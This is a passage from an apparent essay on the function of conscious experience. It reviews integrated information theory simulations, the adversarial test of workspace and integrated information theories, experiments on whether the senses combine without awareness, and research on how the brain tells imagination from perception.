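| 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 1, briefly | 0.27 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.50 |

Integration rose as the animats adapted, and it rose most in the game that required the most memory. In that game, all eight runs that ended with more than 90% success produced integrated networks. Disabling one of the two sensors in the easiest game also increased integration, because the animats then had to rely more on memory.

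But integration was not always necessary. Of the 13 runs that reached a perfect score in the easiest game, seven ended with networks in which Φ was zero. In one of these seven runs, an integrated network had evolved earlier, and the success rate rose sharply when a later generation lost the integration. In the second game, six of the 22 perfect runs ended without integration.

Albantakis and colleagues explain that a network without integration could in principle solve any of these tasks, given enough elements and time. Integrated networks do better when elements are scarce, because combinations of elements can carry out functions of their own. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, describe this advantage as fitting more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections.

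This partly meets Lacalli's demand for an advantage over unconscious mechanisms. The unintegrated alternatives can work equally well, but they need more parts. It is uncertain how far this applies to real brains, because the researchers chose the limit of four inner elements, and the cerebellum shows that evolution can also produce a huge structure made of largely separate modules.

More importantly, the simulations model the evolution of integration, and they bear on experience only if the theory is right that the two are the same thing. The results would be the same if integrated networks were simply efficient and felt nothing. Tononi and Koch hold that a digital computer has almost no experience, whatever it simulates, so by their account the simulated animats felt next to nothing. They hold this even for a computer that behaves exactly like a person. Their theory therefore implies that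 a creature could do everything people do, including settling all of their conflicts, with hardly any experience.

### Testing the two theories against each other

The workspace theory and integrated information theory also make different predictions about the brain. Supporters of both worked with neutral researchers on an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results.

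The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, shown from the front or from one side. Each picture appeared alone and in plain view for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. Participants watched for a few targets, such as one specific face. Many pictures were irrelevant to this task, which helped the researchers separate brain activity related to seeing from activity related to the task. They measured blood flow in the brain in 120 people and magnetic fields outside the head in 102. In the other 34, who were epilepsy patients, they recorded from electrodes already implanted inside the skull. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

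The researchers first asked where the brain carried information about what people saw. Workspace theorists predicted that it would be in the prefrontal cortex, while supporters of integrated information theory expected the back of the brain to be enough. Using recordings from the implanted electrodes, a computer program could tell faces from objects (guessing would be right 50% of the time) with more than 95% accuracy from activity at the back of the brain and about 70% from prefrontal activity. This result was compatible with both theories. The program could also tell which way a face was pointing from activity at the back of the brain, but not from prefrontal activity, except for a faint signal in the magnetic recordings that may have leaked from elsewhere. The researchers found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person was looking at.

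The theories also differed about what happens while a picture stays in view. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, with little in between. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes registered the first burst, but none showed the predicted combination of the two. Integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the experience. Activity did last that long at 25 of 657 electrodes, which was enough to pass the test both sides had agreed on. However, information about which way a face was pointing was weak and faded after half a second, even when the face stayed on the screen.

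Integrated information theory failed most clearly on its supporters' prediction that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture. The researchers found only brief synchrony, mostly in direct response to the picture appearing. They had few electrodes in the earliest visual areas, so they may have missed longer synchrony there. The agreed measure also did not support the workspace theory's prediction of brief links with the prefrontal cortex, but another measure that the researchers tried afterwards did.

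Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that neither theory's central prediction was fully supported, and draws a lesson about measurement as well as about the theories. Several other theories share some of the predictions, so a measurement that counts against one theory may also count against others. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues have since published a plan for testing the two theories in mice and non-human primates, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories* (2026).

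The experiment did not test what experience is for. Participants saw one clear picture at a time and did not have to reconcile sight with hearing, choose between conflicting plans or weigh one need against another. The researchers also did not compare what people could do with and without experience. Ferrante and colleagues say they tested the theories' predictions about where and when brain activity occurs because the central ideas are difficult to test directly. A theorist could give up the claim about the prefrontal cortex and keep the idea of a workspace.

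The results bear indirectly on the claim that the function of experience is to broadcast information. Participants presumably experienced the picture's disappearance and could see which way each face was pointing. If the prefrontal cortex is where the brain broadcasts conscious information, some of what they experienced seems not to have been broadcast. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that this region may deal only with part of what people experience, such as the category an object belongs to. In that case, broadcasting could be useful without being the function of experience in general.

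### Which kinds of integration?

Gillon (2025) offers a recent version of the integration idea in *A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds*. He proposes that specialised modules filter information, work out what it has in common with other situations and arrange it into a story. In more advanced minds, other modules evaluate the self and other people. A further module fuses the results into a single packet. The system then rates the packet's richness on scales such as coherence and emotional importance, and attaches the ratings as a label. Packets with higher ratings have more influence on memory and decisions. Gillon suggests that the strength of the label corresponds to the strength of the feeling, and predicts, for example, that stress should improve memory.

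Gillon does not claim to solve the hard problem, and the label would function in the same way if nobody felt anything. In Gillon's account, an animal without any conscious modules can also settle conflicts, because it already has a decision system in which possible responses inhibit one another until one wins. Packets can improve the animal's decisions by adding information about remembered or imagined situations, but it can reach a decision without them.

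Morsella had objected twenty years earlier that theories of this sort were too general. According to these theories, conscious states integrate information, but most of them do not specify which kinds of integration need consciousness. Much of the information that controls reflexes, digestion and the details of movement never becomes conscious. Other information combines without consciousness, as sight and hearing do at a ventriloquist's show.

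The pupil of the eye is an example of a process that combines several kinds of information without conscious experience. Its size depends on the amount of light, how aroused the person is and how far away they are looking. People may notice the scene getting brighter or dimmer, but only after the pupil has changed. Complexity and control don't distinguish conscious processes from unconscious ones either, because the control of the pupil is also complicated. Defining conscious processes as the consciously controlled ones would be circular.

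Some members of the consensus have tried to specify which kinds of integration involve consciousness. Morsella cites the philosopher Andy Clark, who suggests that conscious states are needed for choosing actions by reasoning and memory, but not for guiding movements from moment to moment. Integrated information theory also has an answer in principle, since under the theory only integration within a system where Φ is at a maximum counts. But Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a realistic brain, and the theory does not identify which of an animal's tasks require such a system.

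Morsella proposes comparing conflicts that people experience, such as whether to hold or drop a hot dish, with conflicts they don't, such as the mismatch between a ventriloquist's voice and the puppet's mouth. He concludes from this comparison that combining the senses cannot by itself be the function of experience, and he suggests looking at conflicts between plans for moving the body.

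## Can the senses be integrated without awareness?

People at a ventriloquist's show do not notice their brains combining sight with hearing, but they do consciously see the puppet and hear the voice. Someone who believes that experience unites the senses can therefore answer Morsella that experience makes both signals available for combining, even if nobody experiences the combining itself. Researchers can test this answer by hiding signals from awareness. If combining requires experience, a signal that a person does not consciously perceive should not combine with one from another sense.

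Baars predicted in 2002 that "consciousness is needed to integrate multiple sensory inputs". Scott, Samaha and colleagues (2018), in *Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations*, explain that the clearest counterexample would be two signals that combine although the person perceives neither. Hiding only one signal is not enough, because when someone hears a sound but fails to see a flash, the sound is in the global workspace, which can broadcast it to the visual areas, and the two may combine there. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch (2014) set the same requirement in their review of the field, *Information integration without awareness*.

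Experiments with one hidden signal still provide some evidence, but how much depends on which signal affects the other. Aller, Giani and colleagues (2015), in *A spatially collocated sound thrusts a flash into awareness*, found that a sound can help people see a suppressed flash if it comes from the same place. Workspace theory can easily explain this, because the sound was conscious. An unseen flash that changes what people hear is harder to explain because, as Delong and colleagues point out, information about such a flash should have stayed largely within the visual system.

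Other theorists make weaker claims than Baars did. Faivre, Mudrik and colleagues (2014), in *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*, note that Dehaene accepts that some neurons outside the workspace, such as those in the superior colliculus, can combine the senses unconsciously. According to Mudrik and colleagues, supporters of integrated information theory could say that a small integrated system combines the senses alongside the larger one that generates the person's experience. The small system would then have a little experience of its own, which the person could not report. The experiments therefore bear mainly on Baars's original claim.

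### Deciding that someone is unaware

All of these experiments depend on establishing what a person did not perceive. *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than a century of disagreement about how to do that. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow had people compare pressures on a finger and rate what they felt on a scale from 0 to 3. Even when people reported no awareness of a difference, they picked the right answer more often than they would have by chance.

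Peirce and Jastrow used a subjective measure, relying on people's own reports of what they perceived. In 1960 Eriksen argued that such reports may show only how sure a person wants to be before claiming to perceive something. Many researchers then turned to objective measures, in which people guess what or where the stimulus was and are counted as unaware only if they guess no better than chance. By that standard, Peirce and Jastrow's participants were aware of the difference.

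Scott and colleagues prefer a subjective measure because they are testing workspace theory. According to that theory, people can report whatever is in the workspace, while unconscious processing within a single sense may be enough for a correct guess. Researchers who weaken a stimulus until people guess at chance may also leave too little of it for any process to use, so a failure to find integration would be weak evidence that integration requires awareness.

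Both measures track access more closely than experience. A person might faintly experience a flash and still press the button for "not seen". But the two measures may differ less than the dispute suggests. Jimenez and colleagues describe an experiment by Prieto and colleagues in which people gave both kinds of answer on every trial. When the researchers converted the answers to a common scale of sensitivity, the results were similar.

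Many studies that use objective measures also have a statistical problem. The researchers test everyone, then keep only those who scored at chance. Delong and Noppeney explain why this does not guarantee that those people were unaware. A score depends on luck as well as ability. Someone whose true accuracy at locating a flash is 55% will still get 50 or fewer right out of 100 on about 18% of tests. Choosing low scorers therefore tends to select people who had bad luck, and their scores would probably rise on a retest (regression to the mean). What they then appear to do unconsciously may depend on an ability that the test failed to detect. Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting people with one set of data and measuring the effect with another, but they seldom do.

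### When one signal is hidden

Delong and colleagues twice ran their experiment with suppressed flashes. A burst of noise came from the left, the centre or the right, from loudspeakers 3° apart. At the same time, one eye received a faint flash on the left or right, slightly above or below the centre. Changing patterns shown to the other eye often kept the person from seeing the flash. People reported where the sound came from, how clearly they had seen the flash, and whether it was in the upper or lower half of the screen.

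In the first experiment, which yielded usable data from 33 people, flashes that people saw shifted their average answer a good deal. The average answers for trials with a flash on the right and trials with a flash on the left differed by 0.52 of the distance between neighbouring loudspeakers. For flashes that people said they had not seen at all, the difference was 0.08. The second experiment, with 18 people, gave differences of 0.51 and 0.09. In that experiment, the researchers kept the brightness constant for each person, so the seen and unseen flashes were physically identical.

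The unseen flashes therefore had an effect, though only about a sixth as large. As a group, people guessed slightly better than chance whether these flashes were in the upper or lower half, so the researchers repeated the analysis with those who individually did no better than chance and found almost the same effect. Delong and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean could affect this selection. Another weakness is that the awareness test used vertical position, whereas the effect on hearing was horizontal. The researchers reply that people judge both equally well near the centre of vision.

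The difference in size may not be due mainly to experience. Activity in the visual system varies randomly from moment to moment, and a weak response could make a flash both hard to see and a poor guide to location. If sight is less reliable on those trials, the weighting rule already implies that it should have less influence. Delong and colleagues regard this as one possible explanation. The other is that visible flashes also engage later brain areas, such as the intraparietal sulcus, where sight and hearing combine more fully.

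Barutchu, Spence and Humphreys (2017), in *Multisensory enhancement elicited by unconscious visual stimuli*, studied a 65-year-old man with posterior cortical atrophy, a disease that damages the back of the brain. He could name pictures of a dog and a bird if they stayed on the screen for a few seconds. When they appeared for only 380 milliseconds, he missed well over 90% of them, and he pressed the response button about as often when there was nothing there.

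He had to press the button as soon as he saw or heard anything. He responded faster to a bark or a tweet when a picture came with it, whether or not the animal matched the sound, and the gain was about the same as in twelve healthy older people. When the picture came well before the sound, he did not press until the sound came, which is further evidence that he did not see the picture. These results suggest that an unseen picture can speed up a response to a sound without any learned connection between the two. However, he also tended to respond faster when the picture followed the sound by 300 milliseconds, which did not speed up the healthy participants' responses. His brain may therefore not have been combining the signals in the usual way, and he was only one patient.

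Moors, Huygelier and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressed visual looming stimuli are not integrated with auditory looming signals*, looked for a similar benefit in healthy people and did not find it. They showed a pattern of rings that seemed to approach to one eye, and suppressed it by showing changing shapes to the other. Approaching objects can be dangerous, so the brain might be expected to combine sight and hearing quickly when it detects them. They measured how much contrast people needed to detect the rings. If the brain had combined the rings with a sound that kept time with them, people should have needed less contrast.

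In the first experiment, with 17 people, short tones in time with the rings gave no clear benefit. The second included tones with the wrong rhythm, and its results were inconclusive. In the third, the rings appeared at the centre of vision and a continuous tone swelled and faded with them. The results were about three times more likely if the matching sound made no difference than if it did. The fourth experiment repeated the second with 15 new people, and the differences between conditions were reversed. When the researchers pooled the second and fourth experiments, the results were eight times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

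The samples were small, and suppression between the eyes may stop the picture from reaching the areas where sight and hearing meet. The results also provide little support for workspace theory. People heard the sounds clearly, so under the theory the sounds could have reached the visual areas and combined with the rings there.

Moors and colleagues give a reason to be wary of some of the positive findings. Many researchers measure how long a suppressed picture takes to break into view. For example, people who can smell roses report a suppressed picture of a rose sooner than a picture that does not match the smell. But the two pictures might come into view at the same time, with the smell only helping people respond to the rose once they have seen it. In that case, people would be combining two conscious signals.

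### Meaning and speech

Sight and hearing can agree or disagree about more than location. Delong and Noppeney tested whether the meaning of an unseen picture, as well as its position, affects hearing. In each of two experiments, 44 people were shown a picture of a bird, a car, a dog, a guitar or a phone on the left or right for 24 milliseconds. At the same time, they heard the sound of one of these things from the left or right and said which side it came from. On half the trials, a picture of a daffodil, which makes no sound, also appeared on the side opposite the first picture.

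The pictures were visible in the first experiment. The odds of locating a sound correctly were about 22 times higher when the picture was on the same side as the sound than when it was on the opposite side. Pictures shifted the perceived location of a sound towards them more strongly if the two matched in meaning, so a picture of a dog shifted a bark more than it shifted the ring of a phone.

In the second experiment, moving coloured patterns came immediately before and after each picture, and people often said they had seen no picture. Even then, the odds of a correct answer were about a quarter higher when the picture was on the same side as the sound. When people saw the picture, its being on the same side nearly doubled the odds. A match in meaning between the picture and the sound strengthened this effect only for pictures that people saw. For unseen pictures, the results were about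 five times more likely if meaning made no difference than if it did.

The contrast between seen and unseen pictures is less certain than it sounds. Its p-value was 0.022, but rose to 0.07 after Delong and Noppeney corrected for the number of effects they had tested. They still give the contrast weight because they had predicted its direction.

People in this experiment also had to choose which of the five things the picture showed. When they had not seen it and the sound didn't match, they did worse than chance, apparently because they tended to name whatever they had heard. An objective measure can therefore be unreliable when one of the signals is conscious, because a person who knows nothing about the picture may not guess at random.

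Studies of speech give similar results to studies of meaning. The McGurk effect disappears when researchers suppress the sight of the speaker's face. According to Mudrik and colleagues, people then hear the syllable that was played, but the mismatch between the lips and the sound still slows their response to whatever comes next. Moors and colleagues describe another study in which people responded faster to a spoken word when a suppressed face was articulating the same word. Some information about unseen lips evidently interacts with the processing of the sound, but it does not change what people hear.

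Delong and Noppeney suggest that this is because the brain needs only simple visual information to shift a sound's perceived location towards a flash. To hear "da" instead of "ba", it has to work out which speech sound the lips are forming, and suppression may interrupt this longer process. If so, the loss of the McGurk effect shows that the brain needs a good deal of visual processing to fuse sight with speech, but not that it needs visual experience.

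### When both signals are hidden

Faivre and colleagues hid a written digit and a spoken digit at the same time. The written one appeared for 30 milliseconds between visual masks, and the spoken one was very quiet and came just after a louder burst of scrambled speech. People then saw a letter and heard a letter, both easy to perceive, and said as quickly as they could whether the letters matched. Afterwards they said whether the digits had matched.

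The researchers expected a hidden matching pair, such as a written 8 with a spoken "eight", to speed up the judgement that two letters are the same, and a hidden mismatched pair, such as a written 8 with a spoken "six", to speed up the judgement that they differ. Whether the digits match can't be determined from either one alone, so such an effect would require the brain to combine them.

In three of the experiments, people first did 96 trials with digits they could perceive. On those trials, they responded 225 to 390 milliseconds faster on average when the digits and letters called for the same answer. The table shows how much faster they were for matching answers once the digits were hidden. A negative number means they were slower.

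| Hidden digit | Earlier practice with perceptible digits | People analysed | Gain when the letters matched | Gain when the letters differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written only | Yes | 17 | 47 ms (significant) | −17 ms |
| Spoken only | Yes | 22 | −11 ms | 37 ms (significant) |
| Both | Yes | 21 | 59 ms (significant) | −32 ms |
| Both | No | 22 | 25 ms | 4 ms |

The third row is the important one, because people perceived neither digit. Their judgments of whether the digits matched were right 47% of the time, slightly less than chance. The researchers also excluded no one from this experiment, so they avoided the problem of selecting unlucky guessers.

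But the effect differed somewhat from the one they predicted. If the hidden digits had prepared people to give a particular answer, both figures in the row should be positive. Instead, people tended to respond faster after matching digits, whether or not the letters matched. When only the spoken digit was hidden, they tended to respond faster after digits that differed. Faivre and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this reversal but do not settle on one. The results still suggest that the brain registered whether two unperceived digits matched, though the statistical support is thin because each significant gain only narrowly passed the usual test.

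The last row suggests that people need conscious practice before their brains can do this. Practice might improve how the brain processes each digit separately, or it might set up the comparison between them, which could then run without awareness. Faivre and colleagues propose training people on odd digits and testing them on even ones, which would help decide between these explanations. The contrast with the third row is also uncertain, because both experiments gave imprecise estimates whose plausible values overlap.

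Faivre's participants already knew that "eight" and 8 go together. Scott and colleagues asked whether people who were awake could learn a new connection between signals they did not perceive. Arzi and colleagues had already taught sleeping people to associate tones with smells, but sleepers might consciously perceive something and forget it before they wake. To find a volume at which people could not make out spoken words, Scott's team turned the sound down until a person had failed six times in a row to pick out a colour word from a stream of numbers.

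They then presented two hidden pairs of words. Each pair was a man's name and a profession, and only one of the two professions was creative. In the test, people consciously perceived one of the names and then one of the professions, and had to say quickly whether the profession was creative. They were slower when the name had been paired with that profession, which indicates that they had learned something from the hidden pairs. This happened when the researchers played both words, when they showed both words, and when they played the names and showed the professions. They also found learning across the senses in another experiment that did not use words.

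Surprisingly, the learned pairing slowed people down. The researchers were looking for any systematic difference, which made a positive result easier to get, but the effect recurred in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. They could not measure how much awareness would have helped, because people seemed to approach the task differently when they perceived the pairs consciously. And because the threshold was subjective, someone who follows Eriksen could say that the participants were aware of more than they admitted.

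Frumento, Preatoni and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious multisensory integration*, applied the same kind of test that Ernst and Banks used on conscious signals. People wore a virtual reality headset that showed a spot on an image of their foot while electrodes sent a brief pulse to the real foot. Eight people compared two stimuli and said which was stronger. When they could perceive the stimuli, the smallest difference they could reliably detect fell from about 3 units with one sense to 1.9 with both, close to the 2.1 the weighting rule predicts.

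Below the threshold of awareness, the smallest detectable difference was about 20 units for touch, 34 for sight and 14 for both together. The lower figure for both senses is weak evidence of an improvement, because the figures varied so much between people that none differed significantly from the others, and the model fitted the data poorly. People did significantly better than chance only when both senses were involved, choosing the stronger stimulus 55% of the time.

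Frumento and colleagues take this as a sign of integration, but accuracy with two senses was not significantly better than with one (p = 0.67). One of two nearly equal scores can be significantly better than chance while the other is not. The experiment therefore does not establish that the second signal helped.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of twelve people. The usual averages showed no difference that they could interpret as integration. When they separated the recordings into four components, one responded differently to a hidden pair than to either hidden stimulus alone, about 200 milliseconds after the pair appeared. They concede that the response to the pair might be only the sum of two separate responses.

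The same doubt applies to other studies of this kind. Frumento and colleagues describe an experiment that tested for the McGurk effect when people perceived neither the sounds nor the lips. The experimenters reported a significant effect but questioned whether it amounted to integration. A hidden sound and a hidden face might each leave a trace in the brain, and both traces might affect a later response without forming a single percept. They thought this might explain the earlier findings too.

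Faivre and colleagues have a partial answer, because a trace of a single digit could not carry the information that two digits match. Delong and colleagues object that comparing two signals is not the same as merging them. Part of the disagreement is about the word "integration", which Mudrik and colleagues use for both forming a unified percept and working out how two things are related. Faivre's results concern only the relation, and Scott's concern a learned association, which does not require a unified percept either.

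An arbiter between the senses has to produce one answer from signals that disagree, which takes more than detecting a mismatch or learning a pairing. The ventriloquist experiments provide the best evidence that the brain can do this with an unperceived signal, but they hid only the flash. No experiment has yet convincingly shown the brain settling a disagreement between two signals when the person perceives neither.

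### Do complex and new combinations need awareness?

Mudrik and colleagues conclude that the brain can integrate some information without consciousness, but is more likely to need it for more complex or less familiar combinations. They think consciousness allows the brain to combine things that are further apart in space, time or meaning. In one study of vision, for example, the brain combined successive movements over shorter periods when people could not see the movements.

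One of their examples of the role of familiarity is an experiment with a small chessboard that people did not consciously see. Whether the king was in check affected the later responses of expert players but not those of novices. Even the experts showed no effect when they had to judge whether a piece was on a black or a white square. Conscious practice may have built a mechanism that can then work without awareness, as Faivre and colleagues suggest for the digits they used.

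Mudrik and colleagues use the same idea to explain the McGurk effect. People rarely see lips form one syllable while hearing a voice say another, so the brain has no ready-made way of joining the two. Consciously perceiving the face might make the new combination possible.

The evidence about complexity fits their conclusion fairly well. The position of an unseen picture affects hearing, but its meaning doesn't seem to, and unseen lip movements do not change which syllable people hear. But researchers have no agreed scale of complexity, so they can always call a combination complex after it has failed to occur unconsciously. Mudrik and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend experiments that vary complexity step by step.

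The evidence for their claim about novelty is weaker. Scott's participants apparently learned arbitrary pairings without perceiving either word, and Barutchu's patient responded faster with mismatched pictures and sounds. A defender could reply that the patient only had to detect that something was there. Scott's results are harder to reconcile with the claim, unless the participants were partly aware of the words.

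Findings from vision alone have also become less secure since the review appeared. It cited evidence that the brain can unconsciously detect absurd scenes and sentences, such as basketball players with a watermelon or the words "I ironed coffee". Biderman and Mudrik failed to replicate the scene effect in 2017, and Rabagliati and colleagues failed to replicate the sentence effect in 2018. These failures weaken the case that complex integration occurs without awareness. They make a role for awareness more plausible but do not show what that role is.

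Mudrik and colleagues warn against concluding that consciousness has no function in integration just because some integration happens without it. They point out that some animals move without legs, yet nobody infers that legs have nothing to do with movement. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Delong's unseen flashes settle the matter. But an experimenter can disable an animal's legs and see what it can no longer do, while removing awareness alone is harder, because most ways of making a person unaware of a picture or a sound also weaken the brain's response to it. When the senses then fail to combine, the cause may be the weak signal rather than the missing experience.

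## Does experience mark which signals come from the world?

The hidden flashes and words in those experiments all came from outside the participants, but much of the activity in a person's sensory systems does not. Someone wondering whether a couch will fit through a door can picture it tilted, and picturing it uses some of the same neurons as seeing it. A brain that weighs sight against hearing therefore also has to distinguish both from signals it has produced itself. Some theorists think experience evolved because it helps the brain do this, and others think the process that makes the distinction also makes a signal conscious.

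### Why imagination and perception can be confused

When the brain uses the same system for seeing and imagining, the same activity can mean either that a couch is there or that the person is thinking about one. Separate systems would avoid this ambiguity, but Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* why they would be wasteful. The system for imagining would have to duplicate everything the perceptual system had learned about how things look and move. Copying only the current scene would not be enough, just as a photograph of a video game doesn't show what will happen next in the game. Reusing the perceptual system takes fewer resources and gives better predictions.

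Recordings from single neurons confirm that perception and imagery overlap. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) describes work by Wadia and colleagues with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients looked at faces and objects and later imagined them. About 40% of the neurons became active again with the same code, according to Nautilus' *The Biological Basis of Imagination*.

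Random neural firing and expectation, like imagination, can be confused with signals from the world. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, the philosopher Matthias Michel points out that neurons that respond to faces sometimes fire as strongly at random as when a face is present. Expecting a picture can also activate the neurons that represent it before it appears.

### Qualities as labels

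A computer can track where information came from by attaching a header to it. An email, for example, carries a few lines that identify its sender and format, and these lines arrive unchanged. In *On the Evolution of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Dessalles and Zalla (1996) argue that a network of neurons can't easily do the same, because each stage of processing turns its input into something different. The retina registers something like a grid of light and dark points. Later stages detect edges and pass on the position and slope of each edge but not the points, so a header attached to the points would be lost.

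If the brain instead had a separate unit for every situation it needs to recognise, it would require an almost unlimited number of them, because colours, shapes, sounds and movements can combine in so many ways. The units would also have no parts in common, so an animal could not easily apply what it learned about one situation to a similar one.

Dessalles and Zalla's solution, taken from Christoph von der Malsburg, is that high-level representations keep the sensory details as parts. When a red car approaches, neurons that respond to its colour, shape and movement fire in step, which binds them into a group. A moment later, the same neurons can join different groups. As part of the high-level representation, the car's redness stays available to memory and reasoning and can serve as a label.

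Dessalles and Zalla distinguish two kinds of label. Perceptual labels identify a situation, so an animal needs many of them. A frog to which all flies look the same cannot learn about particular flies, whereas an animal that experiences colour, smell and sound together has a distinctive label for almost any situation. Evaluative labels, such as pain and pleasure, mark a situation as good or bad. They need a wide range of intensity so that the animal can compare them.

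Perceptual labels also help people work out where a thought came from. A memory that returns with plenty of sensory detail seems like something that happened, while one without it seems like mere knowledge. Dessalles and Zalla take this idea from the psychologist Marcia Johnson. The neuroscientist Jon Simons explains her view in an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. He says that people infer the source of an experience from features such as the amount of detail, because experiences do not come with tags that identify them as real or imagined. On this account, experience provides evidence about the source, and a separate process uses that evidence to identify it.

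Dessalles and Zalla acknowledge having no direct evidence that natural selection favoured the qualities of experience themselves. Selection might have favoured synchronous firing because it labels situations, and the qualities might be a by-product of the firing.

Dessalles and Zalla try to fill the gap with an argument about the vowels in "see" and "fool" and the "a" sound that begins the vowel in "now". Almost every language uses these three vowels, which are acoustically about as far apart as the human vocal tract can make them and also sound very different. They argue that if qualities did nothing, there would be no reason for the differences people hear to match the acoustic ones, and there might even be colours that looked identical but that people could still tell apart.

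Quality space theory could also explain the match. As Michel describes it, the theory holds that red and green feel different because people can tell them apart. If so, differences in experience would match the differences people can detect even if experience played no part in detecting them. Peirce and Jastrow's experiment on unreported differences in pressure also came close to producing the case that Dessalles and Zalla think does not occur, though the participants may have been too cautious in their reports.

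### Monitoring sensory activity

The difficulty with headers arises only if the label has to travel with the signal. In the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, it doesn't have to, because a separate process assesses the signal and produces its own label. The theory was partly inspired by a machine learning technique in which one network generates artificial examples, such as pictures, and another, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Samuel Gershman (2019) applies this technique to the brain in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*.

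Suppose neurons in the visual system signal a red dot. In Michel's version of the theory, a discriminator in the brain checks how far their activity exceeds the usual level of noise and combines this with other cues. It then produces a pointer, which identifies the activity without copying it, and labels the activity, for example as reflecting the world as it is now. The systems that form beliefs use the pointer to find the activity, and the person becomes strongly inclined to believe that there is a red dot.

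According to the theory, the person consciously sees the dot because the discriminator has sent this pointer. If the discriminator never picked up the activity, the person might respond to the dot but would not consciously see it. The discriminator's verdict also persists when the person knows it is wrong, so someone who has been told that there is no dot may still seem to see one, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

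Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming (2022) show in *Perceptual reality monitoring* that no single cue would be enough for the discriminator to tell perception from imagination. Imagined pictures are usually weaker and less detailed than seen ones, but some people have extremely vivid imagery and still experience it as imagined. People can usually control what they imagine, but unwanted images also come to mind, and people can control what they see by moving their eyes. People can predict what they are about to imagine, but the outside world is also predictable because it obeys physical laws. Someone who saw a polar bear suddenly appear in their living room would doubt their eyes.

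Michel argues that the theory explains several oddities of perception. A discriminator relies on an estimate of how noisy the sensory systems are, and that estimate can be wrong. In an experiment by Rahnev and colleagues, adding noise to activity in the visual cortex made people's judgements less accurate but more confident, as one would expect if the discriminator classified noise as signal. In blindsight, damage to the visual cortex reduces both signals and noise. If the discriminator still uses its old estimate of the noise, it will reject signals strong enough to guide a correct guess.

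The theory also explains why a picture fades if a tiny projector on a contact lens keeps it fixed on the retina. Images of real objects shift across the retina when the eyes move, so the discriminator would treat a picture that moves with the eyes as something produced by the eye itself. However, these findings could also result from a process that affects only people's judgements, or from earlier stages of vision. They are stronger evidence that the brain evaluates its own signals than that this evaluation makes the signals conscious.

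### Experiments on telling the two apart

In the best-known early experiment, from 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed the pictures, and they all thought they were only imagining the objects. This suggests that the brain discounts a signal that matches what the person intends to imagine.

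More recent experiments suggest the opposite. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) asked people to detect faint striped patterns (gratings) while imagining gratings. In three experiments, people were more likely to report a grating when they were imagining the same one. But unlike Perky's participants, they knew that real gratings might appear.

Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by testing each person only once. While watching flickering noise, participants imagined a tilted grating and rated its vividness from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a faint real grating appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or the opposite way. After rating their imagery, participants said whether a real grating had been on the screen.

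The researchers compared three models. In each, a person judges a grating to be real if a signal exceeds a "reality threshold", which the researchers set at 2.5. The table shows what would happen if the real grating produced a signal of 1.2 and the person imagined the same grating with a strength of 1.5. It also shows how vivid each model predicts the imagery will be on trials where people say the grating was real, compared with trials where they say it was imagined.

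| Model | Signal | Judgement | Vividness when judged real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing and imagining are separate | 1.2 | Imagined | The same |
| Imagining suppresses seeing | 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 | Imagined | Lower |
| The two add together | 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7 | Real | Higher |

The results, from 272 people, matched the third model. When the two gratings had the same tilt, 41% of people said there had been a real grating, compared with 25% when the tilts differed. In the same-tilt group, people who said the grating was real rated the vividness of their imagery at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.16 for those who said it was imagined.

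The comparison between 41% and 25% is weakened because the researchers excluded 36 people who reported a real grating with the wrong tilt. When the tilts differed, the wrong tilt was the one people were imagining, so this rule would have removed anyone who mistook their imagined grating for a real one. The 25% figure may therefore be too low. The vividness ratings in the same-tilt group do not depend on this comparison.

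A second experiment, in which no grating appeared, ruled out the possibility that people were accidentally rating the real grating instead of their imagery. The researchers recruited people until 40 usable participants had reported a grating anyway, which took the sample to 339. Those who reported a grating rated their imagery at 2.8 on average, compared with 2.29 for the others.

A fixed threshold accounts less well for differences between people. If the threshold is fixed, people who usually have vivid imagery should more often say that a grating is real. They did in the second experiment, but in the first, when the tilts matched, people who wrongly thought the grating was imagined had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials than those who correctly thought it was real (2.48 against 2.11). The difference only just reached significance, but it may mean that people with vivid imagery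 set a higher threshold. Vividness ratings are also an uncertain measure. *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences* (2026) points out that some people may give low ratings because they are unsure what it means to "see" an image.

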